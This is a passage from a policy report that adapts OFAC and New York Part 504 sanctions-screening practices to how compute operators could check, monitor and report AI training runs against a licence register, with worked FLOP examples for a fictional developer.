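An operator can use a risk rating to decide how closely to look at a customer, but someone still has to decide whether to release the chips. OFAC's framework covers such decisions under its third component, internal controls, which are the written procedures staff follow to identify, stop, escalate, report and record activity that may be prohibited.

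### Written procedures

A GPU cloud could apply the procedures that OFAC recommends at each stage of a large order. The salesperson would record who will use the chips, and the scheduling software would keep the chips locked until the licence check is complete. If the order doesn't match the licence register, the compliance officer would take over. The operator would tell the regulator about any order it refuses, and would file the order, the result of the register query and the officer's reasons together. An operator could adopt this sequence unchanged, but it would have to write new instructions for each stage.

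OFAC expects a firm to appoint people to build its compliance procedures into daily operations, and to explain those procedures to the business units that deal with risky activity. At a compute operator, those units should include the engineers who maintain the scheduling software, because an engineer who can assign chips by hand can bypass the lock, perhaps just to help a customer in a hurry.

A program must also adjust quickly when OFAC updates a list, adds a prohibition or issues a general licence. A licence register might change every day, which is another reason for the scheduling software to query it directly.

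When a firm discovers a weakness in its controls, OFAC expects it to introduce "compensating controls" until it finds and fixes the root cause. For example, if a compute operator's scheduling software has been miscounting chip-hours, two employees could approve every large release by hand. This would be impractical for a bank with a million payments a day but easy for an operator with four large orders a year.

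### Part 504's standards for a filter

OFAC says little about how screening software should work, except that a firm should choose and calibrate it to suit the firm's risks and test it routinely. Part 504, the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, is more detailed. It took effect on 1 January 2017 and applies to banks chartered in New York, the New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed check cashers and money transmitters. The department had investigated several of these institutions and blamed the faults in their systems on weak oversight and accountability at senior levels.

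Section 504.3(a) deals with monitoring after a transaction. Section 504.3(b) requires a filtering program "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits, and section 504.3(c) adds standards for the program's data, staff and funding. The program can be manual or automated, and the department doesn't prescribe any technology. The last column of the table is an assessment of how much an operator would have to change.

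| Part 504 standard | Equivalent at a compute operator | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for matching names and accounts suit the firm's risks, transactions and products | Match licence numbers and company identifiers, and calculate the size of the run | Adapt |
| Easily understandable documents explain the filter's purpose and design | Explain the FLOP formula, its assumptions and each reason for holding an order | None |
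| The firm identifies all relevant data, checks its accuracy and transfers it completely | Combine sales orders, chip inventory, allocation logs and resellers' records | Adapt |
| Policies ensure that the firm controls, reports and audits changes to the program | Require approval for changes to the scheduling software, including manual overrides | None |
| The firm has a process for selecting vendors and enough funding to maintain the program | The same, with a check that the vendor has no ties to a developer | None |
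| Qualified staff or consultants run the program and decide on alerts | Add people who understand AI clusters | Adapt |

The data standard would probably take the most work. A payment order normally reaches a bank in a set format that includes the names of both parties. A compute operator, by contrast, may have the contract in its sales system, the chip count in its inventory and a 30-day extension in an email. If nobody enters the extension, the software will underestimate the size of the run even if its formula is correct.

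The department proposed to forbid institutions from altering a program because they lacked the resources to review its alerts, but dropped the ban from the final rule. Institutions must instead document any part of the program that needs material improvement, along with the repairs they have planned or begun, and let the department inspect the documents. A bank may have a good reason to adjust a filter that produces thousands of false alerts, but an operator that receives a few alerts a month has much less excuse, so a licensing regulator could reasonably adopt the ban the department dropped.

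### Three filters that failed

On 24 February 2015, OFAC added the Slovenian software company SIS d.o.o. and its majority owner to the SDN List as drug traffickers. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later explained that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix "d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

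Apple had other information that should have revealed the match. Its records listed SIS at the address OFAC had published. Apple also had the owner's full name, but he was registered as an "account administrator" and Apple screened only "developers". SIS then transferred its apps to two other companies, one of them incorporated days after the listing, and Apple did no further screening.

The violations lasted more than two years, until May 2017. Apple found SIS in February 2017 after improving its software, but kept paying one of the two companies for months. Customers had paid $1.15 million for the apps. Apple disclosed the violations and settled for $466,912.

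A compute operator could make the same mistake if it checked a licence only when a customer signed up. It should repeat the check whenever the customer transfers its reservation to another company or someone else starts paying the bill.

Amazon's violations lasted almost seven years, from November 2011 to October 2018. OFAC (2020) describes orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea" that passed screening because Amazon's software recognised neither the city nor the spelling of Crimea. The software also missed correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List in several hundred cases, so allowing for more spellings would have fixed only part of the problem. The goods and services were worth only about $269,000. Amazon disclosed the violations and settled for $134,523.

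A general licence had allowed firms to wind down their business in Crimea, provided they reported the transactions within ten days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time but lost the licence's protection for another 362, which it reported long after the deadline. A training licence might have similar conditions, such as requiring the developer to send the regulator safety test results halfway through the run. The operator could not tell whether the developer had sent them, so the register would have to show whether the licence was still valid.

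In a more recent case, TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, used two checks to block customers in sanctioned places. OFAC (2026) reports that in June 2021 an employee turned off the first check to install a software update and forgot to turn it back on. The second check didn't work for the mobile app, because since 2018 it had been reading the location of TradeStation's own server in the United States. Over nearly twelve months, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades.

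TradeStation's compliance staff normally received a daily notice of blocked attempts. The notices stopped when a subscription expired, and the staff did nothing about it for more than eight months. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades and settled for $1,110,661.

An operator can avoid this kind of failure by making the lock independent of the licence check, so that the chips stay locked if someone turns off the check or the register doesn't respond. The software should also send compliance staff a daily message confirming that it is working, because a month without alerts would not seem suspicious to an operator with very few large orders.

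### The check, step by step

Suppose an invented developer, Northfield AI, asks a GPU cloud for 20,000 H100s for 90 days, starting on 1 March. The operator could check the order in five steps:

1. Identify the customer and the company that will train the model, which may be different. Ask for a licence number if there is one.
2. Calculate the largest training run the reservation allows. Include any chips the customer already rents and could connect to the new ones.
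3. If the result exceeds the training threshold, query the licence register using the licence number and the developer's company registration number.
4. Compare the register entry with the order. Check the licence holder, the site, the dates and the FLOP limit.
5. Release the chips, hold the order or refuse it, and record the reason.

A sanctions filter should tolerate differences in spelling, but for a licence check the operator should require an exact match on the registration number. If the software accepted similar names, a company called Northfield AI Labs might be able to train a model under Northfield AI's licence. A typing error would delay an honest customer, but staff could usually correct it within a day.

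Most decisions in the final step should be simple:

| What the operator finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| A valid licence covers the developer, site, dates and size of the run | Release |
| The licence starts on 8 March | Hold until that date |
| The licence names Northfield's parent company | Hold until the regulator confirms that it covers Northfield |
| The register doesn't respond | Hold and contact the regulator |
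| The planned run exceeds the licence's FLOP limit | Hold until the customer reduces the order or the regulator raises the limit |
| The run needs a licence, but the developer has none or its licence has expired | Refuse and tell the regulator |

Refusing an order is simpler for an operator than blocking a payment is for a bank. The operator has no property to freeze, so it can return any deposit and rent the chips to someone else. It should still report the refusal, because otherwise the customer could try other operators until a less careful one accepted the order.

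The operator should start the check when the customer asks for a price. A large order usually takes weeks to negotiate, so staff could resolve most problems before the chips are due.

### Possible work and expected work

Northfield's order shows why the second step needs a precise rule. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at full use

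1.5 × 10^26 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent

Northfield needs a licence if the law counts the maximum work the chips could do, but not if it counts the work they would be expected to do at 40 per cent utilisation.

A rule based on possible work is easier to apply because the operator can calculate the figure from the order and the customer can't dispute it. An operator that faces strict liability for the check also needs a clear line. But large training runs don't keep every chip at its peak for months. The rule would require a licence for any 90-day reservation of more than about 13,000 H100s, although a run at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 32,500 to reach the threshold.

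Expected work is more realistic, but it depends on a forecast, and Northfield has a reason to keep it low. Northfield's run would cross the threshold if it achieved more than about 65 per cent of the peak. It could also do so at 40 per cent by using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The run would then use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same reservation.

The law could base the need for a check on possible work and the need for a licence on expected work. Because Northfield's chips could perform more than 10^26 FLOP, the operator would hold the order until the company produced a licence or declared in writing that its run would stay below that threshold. The declaration would state the expected utilisation and number format. With that declaration, the operator could release the chips without a licence and monitor the total FLOP during the run. Northfield would be liable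 if it had lied in the declaration.

The operator should also use expected work when it compares an order with the FLOP limit on a licence. A developer with a licence for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 39,000 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At full utilisation, those chips could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period, so an operator that compared this figure with the limit would refuse an ordinary order. Developers would soon request licences two or three times as large as their runs, and the limits would then constrain training very little. The regulator should therefore approve a utilisation figure and number format with each licence and enter them in the register.

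### What the register must provide

Anyone can read the SDN List, and a bank can search a downloaded copy. A licence register would need several features that a public list of names lacks.

The operator must be able to confirm that an entry is genuine and that the customer is entitled to use it. The regulator could digitally sign each response so that the operator could detect a forgery. The licence holder could approve each order with a one-time code from the register. A company that found Northfield's licence number in a leaked contract could not use it without the code.

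Each entry must also state what the licence covers, including the developer, the run, the permitted sites, the dates and the FLOP limit. The register should keep a running balance of the FLOP remaining. Suppose Northfield has a licence for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and shows it to two cloud providers. Both would find a valid licence, and each might release enough chips to use the whole amount. To prevent this, the register could reserve part of the limit whenever an operator releases chips, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's credit card.

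Licences would expire automatically, but the regulator might revoke one early, for instance if the developer had lied in its application. Operators that had already released chips might not query the register again for weeks. The register should therefore notify them immediately if the regulator revokes a licence or if a developer invalidates its licence by breaking a condition.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange. A public register would let competitors see that Northfield planned a very large run in March, and some of those competitors might also be operators with a right to query the register. The regulator could limit what operators learn by having them submit an order's details and returning only a simple result, such as "covered" or "dates do not match". The one-time code would help too, because an operator could not submit invented orders to discover a rival's FLOP limit.

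The drawback is that outsiders could not easily tell whether the regulator was granting licences fairly. The regulator could publish the details of each licence after the model's release, when they would be less sensitive. The operator would also have to trust a result it could not verify. It should keep the register's signed response as proof of that result, and the law should protect it from liability for the regulator's mistakes.

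### Resellers and tenants

If Northfield rents its 20,000 chips through a reseller, the operator's customer is the reseller, but the licence is in Northfield's name. The two names would not match even though the run was lawful, so the operator has to find out who is behind the order. A case involving Microsoft shows how difficult this can be.

Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft provided software and services worth $12.1 million to sanctioned companies and to users in sanctioned places. OFAC (2023) reports that Microsoft often sold through distributors and resellers, which did not always give it complete or accurate information about the final customers. When Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian company, some employees of Microsoft Russia used a pseudonym to arrange orders for the subsidiary. Even when Microsoft knew the final customer, its screening software did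 not combine the name, address and tax number stored in different databases. Microsoft disclosed the violations and paid OFAC $2.98 million.

The one-time code would solve part of this problem. Northfield would approve the order in the register itself, so the reseller could not substitute a different name for the licence holder. But the code would not help if the reseller claimed that no licence was needed, for example because it was renting the chips to 50 small customers, none of which could come close to the threshold.

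The operator could treat the reseller as a single customer until the reseller names its customers. All 20,000 chips would then count towards one possible training run, which would give the reseller a reason to provide the names. The operator could also refuse to install fast links between servers rented to different customers. Fifty unrelated companies would not need these links, but a developer using 50 invented names would find it much harder to train a single model without them.

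A tenant that owns its servers is a more serious problem for the procedure, because the landlord has no chips to release. The nearest equivalent to releasing them is switching on the power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 28 megawatts, so the landlord would notice it. The lease could also require the tenant to declare the number and type of its chips.

But the landlord switches on the power only once in a tenancy that may last ten years. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The tenant could show a valid licence for its first run and then start another without asking the landlord for anything.

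BIS's remote-access rule makes the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" responsible after a change of use, so a landlord and its tenant could each claim the other is responsible. A training licence law should make the tenant responsible, because only the tenant decides when a training run begins.

The tenant would then be checking itself, much like an operator that trains its own models, so an outside party would have to compare its planned runs with the register. The landlord could have the smaller role of confirming, before it supplies power, that the tenant has registered the cluster with the regulator, and of cutting the power if the regulator orders it to. The check before release therefore needs redesign for landlords, though clouds could adapt it.

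### Runs divided among operators

Suppose Northfield has no licence and rents 7,000 H100s for 90 days from each of five clouds. Expected work is again calculated at 40 per cent utilisation.

| | One cloud | All five |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| H100-hours | 15.1 million | 75.6 million |
| Possible work | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Expected work | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP |

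Each cloud could follow the procedure and still release its chips. Even at full use, 7,000 H100s could not reach the training threshold or the 17.5 million H100-hours suggested earlier as the level for reviewing a customer more closely. Only someone who could see all five reservations would know that Northfield had enough chips for a run above the threshold.

Training across five distant sites would be slower, which would discourage some developers, but a law could not rely on that because distributed training is improving.

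Each cloud should ask Northfield whether it rents chips elsewhere, though a developer that wanted to avoid the licence would presumably lie. The clouds could also compare their records, but Egan and Heim's warning about antitrust law applies here. The clouds are competitors, and some of them train their own models, so Northfield would have good reason to object if they shared details of its plans.

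A regulator could hold the records instead. Each operator would report large reservations before releasing the chips, and the regulator would add them up by developer. If the total could exceed 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would tell the operators to hold the latest order while it questioned the developer. The operators would not need to know where else the developer rented chips or how many it had.

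The reporting level would have to be far below the training threshold. If it were 1 per cent of the threshold, or about 700,000 H100-hours, operators would report any 90-day reservation of more than about 325 H100s. A developer would then have to split a run above the threshold into more than 100 reservations to avoid being reported. Most operators could send these reports automatically from their billing records.

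The regulator would also need to reliably recognise the same customer in different reports. Northfield might use a different subsidiary at each cloud. If the reports contained only names, the regulator could repeat the mistakes that Apple and Microsoft made. Every report should therefore include the customer's registration number, address, owners and ultimate parent, in a standard format. A cloud can only request ownership documents as a condition of doing business, so the regulator should also have the power to demand them.

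As with a single cloud provider's bill, a total above the threshold would not prove that Northfield was training one model. The regulator could ask for an explanation and compare it with records of network traffic. One cloud provider might see nothing unusual in a steady flow of data to an outside address, but records from all five could show that their clusters were exchanging data with one another.

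Pooled records work only if the regulator receives them from every operator involved. If two of the five clouds were in countries that did not share their records, the regulator would see 21,000 chips and an expected total of about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would still have grounds to question Northfield, because those chips could perform more than 10^26 FLOP, but the company could truthfully say that they were unlikely to reach the threshold. Participating countries would therefore need to exchange reservation records before the operators released the chips, and to use the same customer identifiers and method of counting FLOP.

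## Monitoring a training run and reporting a violation

Suppose Northfield AI, the fictional developer, orders its 20,000 H100s from a single cloud provider and declares in writing that its run will stay below 10^26 FLOP. The provider releases the chips on 1 March without a licence. Nobody can know yet whether the run will stay below that threshold, so the provider has to monitor it.

### What Part 504 requires after a payment

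Part 504 separates monitoring from the filtering a bank does before a payment. Section 504.3(a) requires the bank to monitor transactions after execution for possible money laundering and other suspicious activity, which it must report to FinCEN.

The New York Department of Financial Services expects a bank to base its monitoring program on its risk assessment. The bank uses the assessment to write "detection scenarios", patterns that may indicate a crime, and gives each a threshold at which the software raises an alert. For example, a bank might flag anyone who deposits $9,500 in cash three times in a week, because each deposit is just below the $10,000 reporting level. The bank must document its scenarios, assumptions and thresholds in a form that is easy to understand.

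The bank also needs a protocol that specifies how staff investigate alerts, who decides whether to file a report, and how they record their reasons. It must keep reviewing whether its scenarios and thresholds still make sense.

WilmerHale (2016) notes that the final rule is less strict than the department's proposal. The monitoring standards apply only "to the extent they are applicable", and a bank may update its program periodically instead of immediately. A compute operator would need a stricter update rule in at least one case. If it starts renting out a faster chip but its software still assumes the speed of an H100, every compute total for that chip will be too low.

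An operator could otherwise adopt these standards with little change, but it would have to write its own scenarios. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Alert threshold | Assumption to document |
|---|---|---|
| A run approaches the training threshold or its licence limit | 70 per cent of the limit | Utilisation and number format |
| The chips work harder than the customer declared | 50 per cent of peak for a week, if the customer declared 40 | How the operator measures utilisation |
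| The customer asks for more chips or time | The expected total would exceed the limit | The old and new capacity serve the same run |
| A customer that says it only runs finished models appears to be training one | Signs of training on most of its chips for 24 hours | How often the detection software is wrong |
| A cluster exchanges data steadily with another cloud | Several days in a row | What ordinary backups look like |

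### The crossing on day 146

A payment's legality is settled when the bank executes it, so the payment does not become a violation if OFAC adds the recipient to the SDN List the next day. A training run can start lawfully and become unlawful only because the customer keeps it running longer.

At 40 per cent utilisation, Northfield's cluster performs about 6.84 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It will have done roughly 6.2 × 10^25 when the 90-day booking ends on 30 May, well below the training threshold. Now suppose that Northfield asks for another 60 days:

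10^26 ÷ (6.84 × 10^23) ≈ 146 days

The run would cross the threshold around 25 July, four days before the extended booking ends. The provider should therefore treat the extension as a new order and hold it until Northfield obtains a licence or shows that it will use the extra time for something else. If the provider waited until the run crossed the threshold, Northfield would already have a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

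The date also depends on Northfield's declaration:

| How the cluster runs | Day on which it reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 35 per cent of peak, 16-bit numbers | 167 |
| 40 per cent of peak, 16-bit numbers | 146 |
| 50 per cent of peak, 16-bit numbers | 117 |
| 40 per cent of peak, 8-bit numbers | 73 |

With 8-bit numbers, the run would cross the threshold during the original booking, without an extension request to alert the provider. The provider therefore has to document its assumptions, and has reason to set the first alert at 70 per cent of the threshold instead of 80. At the declared utilisation, an 80 per cent alert would come on day 117, but a cluster actually running at 50 per cent utilisation would cross the threshold that day.

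### What an operator can observe

Chip-hours are the most reliable record, because the operator measures them itself for billing. They put an upper limit on the size of any run. To estimate the actual size, the operator also needs to know how much of the chips' peak performance the customer achieved. The standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip shows only how much of the time the chip is busy, and a chip can be busy nearly all the time while doing only 40 per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of. Readings from the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits give a better estimate, but not every operator collects them.

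Power draw and network traffic help show what kind of work the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot would normally exchange data with users all day, and its workload would rise and fall with demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists similar signs and suggests that network switches could supply some of the measurements, so an operator would not have to rely on the chips alone.

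The operator can't tell from any of these records what a run is for. A language model and a model of protein structures may keep the same cluster equally busy. The operator also can't identify the model, so it can't confirm that Northfield is training the one its licence describes.

The operator also cannot reliably tell whether two periods of training were spent on the same model. Northfield could say that it finished its first model on 30 May and wants the next 60 days for a different one. If that is true, neither run comes close to the threshold. But developers regularly save "checkpoints", copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. Northfield could stop for two days, load the last checkpoint and continue training the same model, and the operator's records might look much like those of two separate runs. The law should count all further training of a saved model towards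 the same total, and the regulator would need the power to inspect Northfield's own records when the operator's records don't show whether the model is the same.

The same difficulty arises when a training run is split across locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests checking how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. However, newer training methods let distant clusters synchronise less often, which leaves less traffic to detect, and a developer could probably disguise the rest.

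### Telling training from other work

An operator that can distinguish training from other work can total a run's compute more accurately. If 8,000 of Northfield's 20,000 chips were serving users throughout, only the other 12,000 would count towards the run, and it would reach the threshold on about day 244 instead of day 146.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. The software was correct 98.2 per cent of the time, and it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent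 of the other work as training.

They then tried to hide training from the software with 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with other tasks. Each time, they tested the software on a disguise that was new to it. It did worst when they designed the disguise with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of runs. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the software detected at least 99.6 per cent of it.

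The computation needed for training is difficult to conceal. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on it, because the chips must also calculate how to change the model's numbers. A developer can spread this work out or mix it with other tasks, but can't avoid it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only electric current, using a probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. Their software sorted the recordings into training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It relied partly on the brief dip in power at the end of each training cycle, when the chip updates the model.

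The software detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises tested. The fourth mixed ordinary use of a model with short bursts of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The software detected between 48 and 88 per cent of these recordings, and adding a rule that looked specifically for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. LoRA is mainly used to adjust existing models, so it would be a poor way to hide the training of a new frontier model.

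The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A 90-day run would therefore take between 125 and 293 days, which would give the operator more time to notice it. A developer that already runs a popular chatbot might tolerate the slowdown more easily, since it could mix its training with work that customers pay for.

These results are encouraging, but neither study tested conditions close to those of a licensed run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. A cluster of 20,000 chips may well be easier to recognise, given how well the software did with several, but neither study showed this.

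Monitoring also depends on the type of operator. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer can't alter the readings. This is reasonable where the provider runs the management software, but a bare-metal customer controls all the software on the server and could report false readings. An operator that trains its own models could also send false readings to a regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because the person checking can own it, though someone would have to install and guard the probes inside the data center. A landlord usually has only a meter for the tenant's whole supply, and neither study tested readings from such a meter.

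An operator could therefore use this software to check what customers declare, but a positive result would rarely be enough to accuse anyone, because most large customers that train models will be doing so lawfully.

### Blocking, rejecting and pausing

A bank freezes a payment in which a blocked person has an interest. It rejects other prohibited payments and returns the money to the sender, according to *Office of Foreign Assets Control* in the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners.

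Whether the bank blocks or rejects a transaction, it must report to OFAC within ten business days and attach documents such as the payment instructions or invoices. If it still holds blocked property on 30 June, it must report that property again by 30 September. It generally doesn't have to ask the other party for more information just to complete a report on a rejected transaction.

Ten business days would be too long to wait before reporting a violation in a training run. Northfield's cluster performs about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, nearly a tenth of the training threshold. An operator should report within 24 hours of confirming a violation, using the information it has, and send the remaining documents later.

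It also has to decide what to do with the run. It has three main options, which it can use one after another:

| Response | What the operator does | Nearest equivalent at a bank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Gives the customer an hour to save a checkpoint, then stops the chips | Holding a payment while an analyst reviews it | Expensive chips stand idle |
| Preserve | Keeps the saved model and logs where the customer can't move or change them | Blocking property | The customer may already have a copy |
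| End | Withdraws the chips and returns the customer's data | Rejecting a payment | The customer can continue elsewhere |

Ending the run could be the weakest response if the operator does nothing else. When a bank rejects a payment, the customer gets its money back and has gained nothing. But if a cloud provider ends Northfield's run on day 150 and returns its files, Northfield keeps a model that has already passed the threshold and could resume training from the last checkpoint at another provider. The operator should therefore preserve the model before it ends the run.

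Preservation is less secure than freezing a bank account, because Northfield may already have downloaded a checkpoint. The operator can check its network records for a large outgoing transfer and tell the regulator, but it can't undo the transfer.

OFAC lets banks keep blocked funds from several transactions in one account if a clear audit trail shows whose money is whose. An operator needs a similar record of which files belong to the paused run. It could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, to prove later that it returned everything intact. It can do this with encrypted files without reading them.

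A pause may also affect work unrelated to the violation. Heim and colleagues think an operator can easily cut off a customer's account, but cannot currently target a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If Northfield runs a hospital's transcription service on the same cluster, stopping all 20,000 chips would also stop that service. The contract could require customers to keep such services on separate, identified servers, which the operator could leave running. An operator could also slow a suspicious workload or give it fewer chips while investigating.

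### Who may stop a run

Heim and colleagues argue that operators should separate verifying customers' activities from enforcing the rules, because not every violation calls for the same response. An operator could apply this by pausing a run without waiting for the regulator only when the facts are clear, for instance when its own count puts total compute over the limit and the register lists no licence. If the only evidence is that software has labelled a workload as training, the operator should question the customer and leave the decision to the regulator.

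The pause should last no more than 72 hours unless the regulator extends it. Only the regulator should be able to order an operator to preserve a model for longer or to end a run. Otherwise, an operator that owns an AI developer could shut down a competitor's project.

A wrongful stop would be expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $1.44 million a day, or $4.3 million for a three-day pause, and the developer may also miss a release date. Three more days of training would add only about 2 per cent of the training threshold. When a run is at 70 per cent of the threshold, the operator can therefore warn the customer and let it apply for a licence without pausing the run. The case for pausing is much stronger once a run has crossed the threshold.

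OFAC's procedure for correcting mistakes would suit developers badly. OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) allow a bank that freezes property because of mistaken identity to release it and notify OFAC. If the bank wants OFAC to confirm the mistake first, it can request a "compliance release". Only the firm that froze the property can use this procedure, so a customer who thinks the bank is wrong has to apply to OFAC for a licence. One commenter asked OFAC to answer requests for release by a deadline, such as 30 days. OFAC refused because some requests take longer to review.

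The bank faces a penalty if it releases money in which a blocked person has an interest, but the customer bears much of the loss if the bank wrongly keeps the money frozen. The bank therefore has good reason to keep the money frozen when in doubt. In training, a 30-day delay would leave Northfield's chips idle at a cost of $43 million, so this part of OFAC's system needs redesign.

A developer should be able to appeal a pause directly to an independent tribunal, with a technical expert who can examine the logs and the developer's confidential records. If the regulator doesn't confirm the pause within 72 hours, the run should resume. If the regulator does confirm it, the tribunal could then have two weeks to decide, which would limit the cost of idle chips at that stage to about $20 million.

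A fixed deadline could force the regulator to release a dangerous run. If it had evidence of danger, it could ask the tribunal for more time, and a few extra days of training would usually add little to what the developer had already done. If the stop turns out to be wrong, the regulator should compensate the operator and the developer, unless the developer caused the alert with a false declaration. Having to pay compensation would give the regulator a reason to decide quickly.

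### How long to keep records

OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) confirmed that, from 12 March 2025, firms must keep records of transactions subject to sanctions for ten years instead of five. In April 2024, Congress had extended the time limit for bringing many sanctions cases to ten years, and OFAC wanted the two periods to match.

A training licence law could adopt the same principle, with the retention period based on its own time limit for enforcement. An operator should keep the order, the register's response, the allocation logs, every alert and the reasons for each decision until that limit has passed.

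Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Nine readings a second from each of Northfield's 20,000 chips over 146 days would total about 2.3 trillion readings. At four bytes each, they would fill roughly nine terabytes, which would cost very little to store compared with the cost of the run. The operator could delete most of the raw readings a year after the run ends and keep hourly averages, unless an investigation was still open.

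Conflicting laws are a bigger problem. One commenter told OFAC that European rules require financial firms to delete certain customer records after five years. OFAC acknowledged a possible conflict but didn't change its rule. It said its enforcement guidelines already take conflicts of law into account. A firm that can't comply with both laws must therefore choose which one to break, with no guarantee of leniency.

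An international licensing regime would need to settle this in advance. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect information about individuals more strictly than information about companies. Operators could therefore keep a company's compute totals for ten years and delete its employees' names and login records sooner.

### Defensive reporting

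An operator that fears a large fine may report anything that looks unusual, even if it thinks the customer has done nothing wrong. Filing a report takes little effort and lets the operator show later that it told the regulator. If every operator does this, the regulator may receive too many reports to notice the important ones.

New York's rule shows how hard it is to set the right incentive. The department's 2015 proposal would have forbidden banks to alter a monitoring program to avoid or minimise suspicious activity reports. The ban would have stopped banks from adjusting their software to hide crimes, but it might also have discouraged them from removing scenarios that produced only useless reports. The department left it out of the final rule.

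Too many reports can also slow the regulator's decisions. When a commenter asked OFAC to decide within ten business days whether a reported transaction was blocked, OFAC refused partly because of the number of notifications it might receive. Such delays would badly hurt a developer whose training run is paused.

Detection software could make this worse. Suppose that 150 of a large cloud's 200 biggest customers say they only run finished models, and the operator checks them every week. If the software wrongly flags 3 per cent of them each time, as it did with other work in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, it will produce four or five false alerts a week, or more than 200 a year. Ten similar operators that passed on every alert would send the regulator over 2,000 false reports a year. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if alerts lead to reports to a regulator.

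An operator with 200 alerts a year could investigate each one before reporting it. At two hours each, they would take one analyst about ten weeks. Many would come from the same customers, whose explanations the analyst could keep on file. Banks have a much harder task, and OFAC still encourages them to investigate a match before they block property.

The law could therefore require two kinds of report. Operators would automatically report the large reservations and running totals, without accusing anyone. They would report a suspected violation only after an analyst had questioned the customer and written down why the answer was inadequate. An operator that investigated properly and decided not to report should not be penalised merely for being wrong, because otherwise it would still be safer for operators to report everyone.

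### Customers' privacy

The Commerce Department's 2024 customer-identification proposal would have required cloud providers to report certain training runs by foreign customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, argues in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that this duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. The Act prohibits cloud providers from giving the government information such as a customer's email address, telephone number or credit card number without a subpoena or other legal process. The reports would have included such details.

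CDT supported the aim of preventing malicious use. It asked the department to drop the forced disclosures, limit them to companies the Act does not cover, or explain how they could be lawful. It also objected that providers would have to collect too much information about customers and keep it for too long.

The legal argument is a serious objection to a regulation, because an agency can't override an Act of Congress. It would have less force against a training licence that Congress created, since the same law could authorise specific disclosures. Congress would still have to decide whether those disclosures were justified. It could limit automatic reports to the company's name, its registration number, the number of chips and the total FLOP. The regulator would then need a court order or subpoena to obtain payment details or employees' login records.

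A developer can also consent in its licence application to operators sending the regulator these few facts. That consent would not cover customers that never applied for a licence, the ones the regulator most wants to find, so it can't replace a clear legal power.

Monitoring could invade privacy even if the operator never opens a customer's files. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code, training data or model weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used more detailed measurements of chips' physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. A regulator that installed Gargiulo and Kulp's probe throughout a data center could end up with a record of the trade secrets of the data center's customers.

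Recording less detail could reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in every 256. The probe could also analyse each recording on site, report only whether the chip appeared to be training, and delete the measurements within minutes. The operator would then have less evidence if a developer appealed, so when it pauses a run, it should keep that run's recordings until any appeal is over.

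## Testing and auditing whether the checks work

A GPU cloud provider that receives four large orders a year could run a faulty licence check for months without noticing. Even if the fault let an unlicensed order through, the records might look normal. Firms use testing and auditing, the fourth component of OFAC's framework, to find such faults before a customer discovers them.

### What OFAC and New York require

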